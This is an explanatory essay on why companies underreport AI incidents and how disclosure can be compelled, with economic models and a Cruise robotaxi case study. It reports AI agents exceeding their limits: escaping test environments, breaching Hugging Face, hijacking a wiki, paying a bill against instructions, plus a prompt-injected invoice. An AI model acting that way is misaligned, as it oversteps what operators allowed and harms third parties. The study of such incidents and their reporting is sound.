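# Why companies underreport AI incidents and how disclosure can be compelled

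## What is an AI incident, and what does it mean to underreport one?

Incident reporting means telling a person or body responsible for safety that a product has failed or nearly failed. Aviation, nuclear power and the drug industry have relied on it for decades to learn from failures and hold companies accountable for them. AI companies came to it late. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report certain events.

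Incident reporting rules all depend on the company itself, which is usually the first to know that its product has failed. Sometimes nobody else ever finds out. The company also has the most to lose from a report. Underreporting is any gap between the incidents that occur and those that the proper recipient learns of, fully and on time. It includes cover-ups, but also failures that a company's monitoring misses and events that a company keeps quiet about because no law requires it to report them.

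### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use and finds that they disagree on whether an event that harmed nobody should count. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that anyone can submit cases to, includes both harms and near harms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only harm that has occurred, and the EU's AI Act does the same for the "serious incidents" that companies must report. Most categories in California's law require death, injury or other harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

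Sources also differ on whether they include attacks on AI systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covered cyberattacks that target AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, whereas Wei and Heim leave such attacks aside.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or breaks a limit set for it. This definition is broad because a narrow one would exclude many of the unreported events that a study of underreporting needs to cover. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

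In 2026, governments worried most about a narrower kind of failure, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out a task by taking actions on its own) went beyond what its operator allowed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines these failures most exactly. It contains ten voluntary recommendations, published in October by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the task or keep humans in oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator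 nor an attacker directed the action. A control near miss is an occurrence that stopped short of this but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it.

A hypothetical case shows how the terms differ. A wholesaler gives an AI agent a copy of its accounts, asks it to match invoices with deliveries, and tells it not to make any payments. An engineer has mistakenly left the password to the firm's real bank account in the same folder.

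- The agent opens the file with the password. A colleague happens to be watching the activity log and stops the run. This is a near miss: the agent has broken no limit yet, but it easily could have.
- Nobody is watching. The agent sees that a supplier's bill is overdue, logs in to the bank and pays it. This is a control incident, and it remains one if the bill was genuine and the bank reverses the payment within the hour.
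- A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that directs the agent to pay a different account, and the agent obeys. The wholesaler has lost money through an AI system, so this is an AI incident. It is no control incident, because the agencies treat an action that follows from a planted instruction as instructed.

An event can meet the federal definition without causing harm or affecting anyone outside the company, and the definition covers limits that the operator never wrote down. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is usually understood as one in which a computer system is the target. However, the definition depends heavily on the word "significant". The agencies leave a common severity score to future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime, so two developers could log the same event differently and both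 follow the guidance.

### From the event to the public record

A failure goes through several steps before the public learns of it. Someone notices it, staff escalate it, lawyers classify it, the company sends a report, and the recipient checks the report. The process can stop at any of these steps.

AI incidents are hard to notice. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers run automatic filters on a model's inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers on the exchanges that the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. People see only a small part of this data. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October 2026 that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing.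 The volume of data is too great for any other method.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Customers of commercial services soon complain if something breaks. An agent that wanders out of a test environment has no customer, so the share of incidents that escapes notice there may well be higher. Events in the summer of 2026 give this some support. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the first publicised case of an agent breaking out of a test, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Johnson writes that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of such escapes may have occurred that summer. This is a guess by people close to the systems,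 and its looseness suggests how little the monitoring recorded.

The person who receives an alert has to decide whether it is a false alarm. A monitor sensitive enough to catch rare failures also produces many false alarms, so a tired engineer may dismiss a real incident, which then goes no further. If the engineer escalates the event, lawyers compare it with the legal definitions. California officials said that the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents fell short of the state's reporting threshold, although OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the same event. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, uses this contrast to argue that current thresholds exclude important failures.

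How incidents are classified also determines how many are counted. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem in the field whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. For example, an Anthropic model whose task was to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website, which a register could record as one incident or twenty.

A candid incident report states what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these facts would be just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor, which gives the drafter a reason to leave some out. Gaps can also be innocent. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*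 (2026) that a short deadline requiring a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports. Outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of gap apart without an investigation, and GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent one.

The last step, from the recipient to the public, often fails as well. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the developers' own announcements, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. GovAI does not list mandatory reports among these sources, even though several jurisdictions already require them.

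Public tallies count only the incidents that become known. The Stanford AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) describes these numbers as severe underestimates and blames commercial disincentives and high legal thresholds. Commercial disincentives are a plausible cause, but legal thresholds can explain only a little, since the Index draws on a database of press reports and public submissions, where no legal threshold applies. The rise in recorded incidents doesn't prove that AI systems fail more often, because wider use and closer press attention would also increase the count. Measuring underreporting requires knowing how many events occurred as well as how many were recorded. Older fields sometimes have both numbers. Wei and Heim, for example, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft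 reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, but no comparable figure exists for AI.

### Four kinds of silence

The points at which a failure can drop out reduce to four kinds of silence, which call for different remedies.

| Silence | Where it arises | In the wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | Nobody sees the event, or nobody recognises it for what it is | The payment sits in the bank statement and no one connects it with the agent |
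| Below threshold | Staff or lawyers know of the event and judge that it need go no further | The lawyers find no rule that covers a payment the bank has reversed |
| Incomplete | The report omits a material fact and the recipient fails to catch it | The report describes the payment and leaves out the password in the folder |
| Late | The report arrives after the deadline, or too late to be of use | The bank hears two months on, when it can no longer reverse the payment |

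A company cannot disclose incidents it does not know about, but it decides how closely to monitor for them. Unnoticed incidents are therefore hard to judge, because poor monitoring may result from cost or technical difficulty but also spares the company a duty to report.

Companies can lawfully stay silent about incidents below the threshold, and some threshold is necessary. The Frontier Model Forum warns that very broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and it prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Its members are the developers who would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in the answer, but the warning about volume is sound. The drawback is that near misses mostly stay inside the company. Older high-risk industries collect them systematically because they reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted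 system for doing so in AI.

An incomplete report can do more damage than no report, because the recipient believes the matter is closed. Lateness includes both the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to report it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, so most of the delay came from detection. Outright concealment is also a form of lateness, because a company that knows it must report and files nothing is late from the day the deadline passes until it reports.

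### Four audiences

Whether a company has underreported an incident depends on who needed to know, because a company can report fully to one audience and tell another nothing. The last three practices on the federal agencies' list cover reporting to affected parties, government and the public. Other developers are a fourth audience.

The injured party needs the earliest and most detailed notice, because it may have to change passwords, correct records or call off an investigation. It is also the most likely to sue. A company therefore has less reason to warn a victim who probably won't discover the damage than one who will find out anyway.

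Regulators want to know whether a company broke a rule and whether the rules are adequate, but these aims conflict. Wei and Heim found that systems which serve both accountability and learning are rare among the industries they studied, because learning depends on candid reports and the prospect of a fine deters people from making them. A developer may tell a regulator what the law requires and withhold the more instructive details.

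Other developers could use those details most directly, because they train similar models that may have the same weakness, but they are also competitors. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That November, it was still unclear how companies were using the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Forum has since reported that sharing led to concrete security improvements at member firms, though it named none. It also cautions that if sharing with peers triggers a duty to report to government, companies "will rationally limit what they share".

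Public disclosure reaches customers, investors and voters, and it cannot be taken back. A company may have a good reason to delay, such as a flaw that attackers could still exploit, or it may only want to avoid embarrassment. Beyond its legal duties, the choice is largely its own. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that after the recent escapes, companies decided how, when and what to report. A company may even publish early if the injured party is about to publish a less favorable account.

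### The comparison with cars and medicines

Cars and medicines are useful comparisons because their makers have had reporting duties for decades, and there is a long record of how companies met or evaded them. Their harms are also easier to count. A crash leaves a wreck, a police report and people who know what happened. A patient who falls ill has a doctor and a prescription, even when it is uncertain whether the drug caused the illness. Researchers can compare such records with the companies' reports to estimate how much went unreported. Many AI harms leave no comparable records. Wei and Heim mention psychological manipulation and violations of civil liberties. The harm from a single model may also be spread thinly over many people, and the evidence of a control incident may be in logs that only the developer holds. Robotaxis fall in between, because they are AI systems whose failures can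 cause crashes. The lessons from older industries about companies' motives probably apply to AI developers, but the reporting rates do not, and the true rate for AI could be much lower without anyone being able to tell.

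## Why would a company keep a failure quiet?

A company that discovers a failure can report it or say nothing, and the choice depends partly on money. Reporting has a cost, D, which includes lost customers, legal fees and delayed product launches. Silence costs nothing unless an outsider finds out, which happens with probability p. In that case the company incurs D anyway, plus a fine F for failing to report and an extra loss of trust R for having kept quiet.

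### The break-even point

The expected cost of silence is p × (D + F + R). Reporting is cheaper when this exceeds D, that is, when

p > D / (D + F + R)

The table applies the formula to invented figures, in millions of dollars.

| Cost of disclosure (D) | Fine (F) | Extra loss of trust (R) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 98% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 25% |
| 500 | 1 | 50 | 91% |

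With a fine of 1 million dollars and no loss of trust, a company does better financially by keeping quiet unless it is almost sure that someone will find out. If customers punish the cover-up as heavily as the failure itself, the chance of exposure at which disclosure becomes the better choice falls by half. A fine of 100 million dollars halves it again. A company that puts its chance of exposure at one in ten would still keep quiet in every row of the table.

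In the last row, the failure costs ten times as much but the fine and the loss of trust do not grow with it, so the break-even point rises back to 91%. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to hide their worst failures, unless those failures are also easier for outsiders to find.

D can be large even when nobody is hurt. Three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost to OpenAI in the millions of dollars.

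The formula treats a company as a single decision-maker that only weighs costs, but real decisions differ. Some managers report a failure because they think it is right. If a fault keeps doing damage, the cost of staying silent also rises every month. Other factors favor silence. A cost that may come in three years weighs less than one due now, and the manager who made the decision may have left by then. The company also has to guess p, and if it holds the only logs of the event, it can reasonably guess low.

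Cyberattacks on listed companies offer a rough test, because share prices measure the damage and later records often show when the company first knew. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks between 2010 and 2015 that companies disclosed at once with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Companies lost 0.72% of their market value in the month after disclosing an attack, and 3.56% in the month after a withheld attack was discovered. Taken at face value, these figures mean that withholding an attack has a lower expected loss when the chance of discovery is below about 20%.

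However, the hidden attacks probably differed from the disclosed ones. Amir and colleagues read the gap as a sign that companies hide the more severe attacks, and two other measures of severity support them: the companies' own damage estimates, and an index based on the type of data, the number of stolen records and the source of the breach. If the hidden attacks were worse, disclosing them would have cost more too, so the true break-even point was higher than 20%. Part of the gap may also be punishment for the silence, which is R in the formula. Companies followed by more financial analysts, and so at greater risk of discovery, were more likely to disclose. This is only a correlation, but it fits the formula.

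### Why silence does not give a company away

In principle, customers and investors could push companies to disclose failures without any law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains it. Suppose every company knows how safe its product is and can prove it at no cost. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume that each product is average. The safest company then discloses how safe its product is, because it is better than average. That lowers the average among the silent companies, so the next safest discloses too, and so on until only the most dangerous company is silent and buyers can infer that its product is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it worked reliably, reporting laws would be unnecessary.

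A company can benefit from keeping a failure quiet when outsiders cannot tell whether it has any news to hide. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) makes this point about managers who withhold information that would move the share price. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies the same idea to dangerous products. In their model, a company reveals its product's risk only if that risk is lower than buyers assume for silent companies.

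An example with invented numbers shows how much this protects companies that keep quiet. A hundred developers sell products whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 25 of the developers have never measured theirs. Buyers cannot tell these 25 from developers that know their risk and keep quiet. In the model's solution, buyers assume a risk of 67 for any silent company. Of the 75 developers that know their risk, 50 are below 67 and disclose it. The other 25, whose average risk is 83, stay silent, as do the 25 that never measured theirs, whose average is 50. The average across all the silent companies is 67, so buyers are right about the group but cannot tell which companies are dangerous. Even if only one developer in the hundred had not measured its risk, about nine others could conceal theirs.

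AI developers are often unaware of their own failures, which makes ignorance a believable excuse for not reporting them. OpenAI did not notice its agent's intrusion into Hugging Face for over a week, according to a Reuters report summarised by Paganini (2026). Outsiders could not tell that silence from concealment. In the German wiki incident, by contrast, OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about a swarm of its agents that had hijacked the site, and confirmed the events only after Reuters had published them, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

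Unravelling also needs sceptical buyers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. On average, the players who withheld bad news correctly expected to get away with it. A game for small stakes is weak evidence of how large investors behave, but most users of an AI product get little feedback on what its maker has kept from them.

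Even fully sceptical buyers would put pressure only on the companies they buy from. The owner of a website an agent has broken into may not be a customer of the agent's developer. A disclosure can also damage a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why all cigarette manufacturers, including those with less harmful cigarettes, were reluctant to discuss long-term harm. Similarly, an AI developer that describes how its agents escaped may make customers wary of all agents, including its own.

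### The reward for not looking

A law that forces companies to report what they know gives them a reason to avoid finding out about problems. Suppose a developer would earn 100 million dollars without running a safety test. The test costs 3 million and is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Publishing a good result would raise earnings to 120 million, and publishing a bad one would cut them to 84 million. If the developer had to publish either result, it would earn an average of 99 million after paying for the test, so it would do better not to run it.

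If the law requires publication, a developer that tests earns 102 million on average. That is only 2 million more than it would earn without testing, which does not cover the cost of the test, so it skips the test. If the developer may hide a bad result, buyers become a little suspicious of silence, and any silent company earns 95 million. Testing then brings in either 120 million or 95 million, an average of 107.5 million. That is 12.5 million more than the developer would earn without testing, so it runs the test.

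Polinsky and Shavell prove that, as in these examples, information about a product's risk is generally worth more to a company that may keep it secret. This holds if companies pay for no harm, or only for harm they cause through carelessness. It doesn't hold if they must compensate every victim regardless of fault, because buyers who know they will be compensated have no reason to ask about the risk. Few people would rely on that exception for AI, where a harm may fall on people who didn't buy the product or be too large for the company to pay for. Polinsky and Shavell also find that society can be better off under either mandatory or voluntary disclosure, and they could not identify any simple conditions that determine which is better.

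How much the result should worry a regulator depends on what the regulator wants to learn. In the model, voluntary disclosure brings out more good news but leaves bad results hidden, so it doesn't directly help a regulator that wants to hear about failures. But a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in private can repair it, and the model leaves out this benefit, which matters a great deal for AI. A law that discourages testing could leave flaws in place that nobody knows about, including the developer.

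Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) raise the same worry about AI in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe a similar problem with laws that tie reporting to a company's own risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company can avoid the duty to report by doing a poor assessment or none.

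Polinsky and Shavell note in passing that a duty to disclose would do no harm if the government could fully control how much companies test. A duty to disclose therefore works best alongside a duty to test, though regulators rarely know enough to specify every test a company should run. Bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one.

### Cheaper to confess

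A regulator can also reduce fines for those who come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains the economics. Suppose the fine for a hidden offence is 100 million dollars and the regulator catches one offender in four. An offender who keeps quiet then expects to pay 25 million. If the regulator offers a certain fine of slightly less than 25 million to anyone who confesses, confessing becomes the better choice, and breaking the rule is hardly more attractive than before. The regulator saves the cost of catching those who confess, and they avoid the risk of the full fine.

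The scheme works less well for AI incidents, because the regulator controls only the fine. A company that discloses still faces lawsuits and lost customers, which probably make up most of D. If D and R are each 50 million, the fine is 100 million, and the chance of discovery is one in ten, silence costs 20 million on average, while disclosure costs 50 million even if the regulator waives the whole fine.

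### Pressures on AI developers

Candid incident records are useful to plaintiffs in any industry, and the courts have recently given technology companies more reason to worry. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, while about two thousand similar lawsuits awaited the outcome (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, finds that many companies instead keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm. Such a company may be able to tell outsiders truthfully that it has no incident records. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding liability. This would make the company's own products safer, but other developers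 and the public would learn nothing from the incidents.

Lawsuits can also encourage disclosure. Amir and colleagues write that lawsuits follow the disclosure of a cyberattack almost automatically, and they suspect that this is the real reason when companies call an attack too minor to mention. Yet in their data, the companies that disclosed were more often in high-technology industries, where the risk of litigation is high. They explain that a company has more to fear from silence when shareholders are likely to sue it for hiding bad news. The risk of litigation therefore gives companies reasons both to disclose and to stay quiet, and which is stronger depends on whether plaintiffs can discover the concealment.

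Competition between developers also creates a coordination problem. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, note that a developer may refuse to report without some assurance that its competitors will do the same. If one laboratory admits that its agents have escaped, its customers can move to a rival that has hidden the same problem. If every laboratory reports, customers have less reason to switch, so each admission costs less. A reporting duty that binds all developers therefore lowers D as well as punishing silence.

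A company about to sell shares has a further reason to think about when it discloses a failure. *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading* explains that companies going public can reassure ordinary investors, who fear that better-informed buyers will leave them with the bad shares, by disclosing more, but that strategic silence can also help a company get a higher price. Managers may profit personally as well. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in cases where companies withheld news of a cyberattack. Managers were less likely to trade before disclosure where state law clearly required a report, and more likely to where disclosure was left to their judgement.

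Finally, a developer that explains in detail what went wrong helps its competitors avoid the same failure, and it can learn from their reports without publishing any of its own. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on an online forum, calls the result "safety hoarding". It cites interviews in which people at self-driving car companies described crash data as a competitive advantage. The evidence for AI laboratories is thinner, consisting mostly of remarks by current and former staff about unpublished research, and the post concedes that lack of time probably explains most of why the research goes unpublished. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it. This would stop developers from benefiting without contributing, but it would not make reporting a failure any less embarrassing.

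### Failures that stall inside the company

Many failures go unreported although nobody has decided to hide them. For example, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), before the breach the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

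Large organisations tend to split the knowledge needed to report an incident among several teams. The engineers who run a test see an agent behave oddly but may not know the reporting law. The security team looks for outside attackers. The lawyers know the law but hear only what the others think worth mentioning. If an incident has to pass through four people, and each passes on nine in ten serious cases, only about two in three get past all four. Where nobody is clearly responsible for reporting, each team can assume in good faith that another has done it.

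Employees who could report a failure face a similar trade-off. An engineer who raises an alarm may delay a colleague's launch and look foolish if the alarm is false, while the benefit goes mostly to people the engineer will never meet. Review before publication can also hold back a report. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI policy researcher who said that it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who partly disagreed and said that the company published most of its research on extreme risks. Both were talking about research papers in 2025 or earlier. Incident reports may face stricter review because they describe failures that have already happened.

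Companies can change these habits. CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem in its tests and automatically pause the work if the problem went unresolved. The automatic pause is probably the more important change, because a test used to continue if an engineer did nothing. Now someone has to resolve the problem before the work can go on, and that person is likely to remember it if a lawyer asks about it later.

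Amir and colleagues also found that companies that hid cyberattacks had weaker governance on average, with more entrenched managers and more reported weaknesses in their internal controls. Poor controls might make it easier for managers to hide an attack, or they might keep news of it from reaching anyone who could disclose it.

### Good reasons to wait

Keeping an incident quiet can protect people. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Publishing the details before the software's maker had fixed the flaw would have shown criminals how to exploit it. A full description of how a model helped someone design a weapon may never be safe to publish.

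A company may also stay quiet because it does not yet know what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the Hugging Face breach, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete but gave no date (Fortune, 2026), and it published the report in late August. A hurried account could have led other developers to fix the wrong thing. When a full report would get in the way of containing the damage, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice that an incident has occurred, followed by a thorough report once it is over.

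Victims have a claim to privacy too. A conversation in which a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves may be the most instructive record a developer has, but the person's family may not want anyone to read it. If an AI agent breaches another company's systems, that company may want time to warn its customers before the breach becomes public. These are reasons to remove names and private details, but they seldom justify hiding the event itself, and a regulator can receive the details in confidence.

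Companies that want to conceal a failure can borrow any of these reasons, so outsiders need ways to tell the difference. These questions help:

- Whom does the company leave uninformed? If the wholesaler's agent got into the bank through a flaw in the bank's login page, the wholesaler should not publish the flaw. It has no good reason to keep it from the bank.
- How much does the silence cover? An attacker can use the technical details of a flaw. The bare fact that an incident occurred is rarely of any use to one.
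- When will it end? A company that is waiting for a repair or an investigation can name the event that will end the wait, and usually a date by which it will explain any further delay.
- When did the company write the reason down? A note from the day of the decision is much better evidence than an explanation that it gives after a journalist has called.
- Did anyone profit in the meantime? Share sales by managers who knew of the incident, or a funding round that closed before the announcement, call for an explanation.

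None of these questions settles a case alone. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, which counts against the company, though it could have been preparing an announcement when the story appeared. A dated internal record would show whether it was, but outsiders can't see such records unless the company releases them or someone can compel it to.

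## What happened when Cruise left the dragging out of its crash reports?

After a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise and General Motors (GM), which controlled it, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish what Cruise's staff had known and what they had told regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator, which made it public. The report quotes internal messages of a kind that outsiders seldom get to read. They show, almost hour by hour, how Cruise left the dragging out of two federal crash reports even though more than a hundred employees had heard about it.

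### The crash and the night after it

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing Market Street against a red light stopped in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her, threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and drove off. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a minor side impact. Cruise cars were supposed to pull over after a minor collision, travelling up to 100 feet if necessary, so the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Luu, who published notes on the law firm's report, the car reached 7.7 miles per hour and stopped early only because one wheel was spinning against her leg, which the software misidentified as a faulty sensor.

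The first news stories blamed the robotaxi alone, and the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan, though police later found the Nissan's driver most at fault. Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct the story. Their press office told reporters that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The people who drafted that line believed it at the time.

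Evidence of the dragging was already reaching Cruise. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood along the car's path. The car's full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system alerted nobody until 6:28. At 3:45 am the director of systems integrity told an internal chat channel with 77 members that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under it, and he replied that he believed so. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 am crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people.

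Senior leaders met at 6:45 and decided not to correct the public statement. One employee described their mood as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". The press office kept telling reporters about the complete stop well into the afternoon, and several outlets published that account.

### The conversations of 3 October

Cruise contacted officials quickly, and by the end of the day its staff had spoken to five groups of them.

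| Time | Officials | Did staff raise the dragging? | What the officials saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | San Francisco mayor's office | No | The full video, with connection problems |
| 10:30 am | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | No | A video that cut out before the car moved again |
| 11:30 am | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, and the highway patrol | No | Disputed |
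| About 12:30 pm | California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | No | Nothing, because this was a phone call |
| 3:30 pm | City transport, police and fire departments | Only when asked | The full video, several times, without problems |

Cruise staff had prepared to discuss the dragging with NHTSA. According to notes from their preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the engineer had an answer ready about why it happened. Nobody asked, because the engineer's home internet connection failed and the video stopped too early. Someone later marked the answer "not discussed". A Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the meeting had gone as well as it could, though he expected questions once NHTSA had the complete video.

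The DMV meeting went the same way. Shortly afterwards, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that her "bigger concern" was that no regulator had understood that the car moved after running over the pedestrian. Others seem to have been relieved. One interviewee recalled a participant saying Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask". Nobody at Cruise called either regulator back to explain that the car had moved.

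### Two reports and a correction

Cruise also had to report the crash in writing under NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, which requires named manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The order covers self-driving cars and cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and brake while a human stays responsible. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the version in force in 2023 required a company to report a crash within one day of learning of it, update the report on the tenth day, and update it again the next month if the company had learned anything important. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

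A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report. He sent it for approval to two lawyers, including the deputy general counsel, and to a communications director. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian in front of the AV" to "deflecting" and removed a line about the car being undamaged, but no one suggested adding the dragging. The paralegal filed the report at 2:37 pm on 3 October, about an hour after colleagues uploaded the full video to NHTSA.

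Before filing the ten-day report, the same paralegal asked three colleagues for news about the incident, particularly about the pedestrian. One said there was none, meaning no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that nothing had changed, and on 11 October filed a report stating that there were no updates. Cruise required a supervisor's approval only if the paralegal wanted to change something, so an error in the first report would carry over into the second unchecked.

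Cruise made the correction on 3 November, after GM had pressed for it and Cruise's chief legal officer had told staff to be complete. Even then, one of the company's lawyers thought it unnecessary because a recall notice with the same information was about to go out. Staff defended the earlier reports by saying that the order only required them to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. Quinn Emanuel rejected this reading, which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details". NHTSA already had the video, which is a better defence, but a regulator that uses written reports to decide which crashes to investigate cannot do so if it has to find the main fact in one of nine camera views.

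### What did the DMV see?

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without a driver. The DMV stated in its order that the footage Cruise showed on 3 October had ended when the car first stopped. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video.

The evidence conflicts on whether Cruise played the full video for the DMV. All but one of the Cruise participants remembered the full video, and the other agreed with the DMV that it was not shown. Cruise's security analysts found several versions on the engineer's computer and could not determine which he had played. He told them that his media player's history listed only the full one, but he could not remember whether he had used that player or a web browser. The meeting agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. At about 1 am, before anyone in management knew of the dragging, a senior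 executive had wanted to show regulators this clip, and two colleagues had objected. When Cruise showed the DMV a different video on 13 October, an official asked where the nine-camera view was. This does not establish that the DMV had seen the full video, because according to Luu's notes the 12-second clip also had nine views.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video, but that the connection may have failed at the crucial moment. Several participants also recalled that some officials had looked away in shock. The firm rightly thought it didn't matter which video was played, because Cruise should have told the officials about the dragging in any case, which nobody disputes.

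The utilities commission had a similar dispute with Cruise over their phone call. The commission's analyst swore that the Cruise employee had neither shown nor offered her a video. He said he had offered one and she had declined, and an internal comment dated 10 October, before the dispute began, supports his account. Cruise sent the commission the full video on 19 October, the deadline for answering a request for information. The written answer sent with it described the car pulling over but again did not mention that the woman was underneath.

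### Did Cruise mean to mislead anyone?

The law firm blamed the omissions on poor leadership, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a plan to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the complete video to NHTSA and showed it to three city departments on the same day, which would make little sense if Cruise were trying to hide it from the DMV.

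The internet connection explains what some officials missed on their screens, but not the written reports or the false statement to the press. The plan to wait for questions doesn't explain what happened once staff knew that the questions had not come. The messages from that afternoon best fit the possibility that staff had no scheme to deceive anyone but were content to leave the regulators with the wrong impression.

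The firm's findings also call for some caution because Cruise and GM were its clients and it did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the report disclosed nothing about GM's internal discussions. He also argued that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally, and that details in the report supported this, although its conclusion did not go that far.

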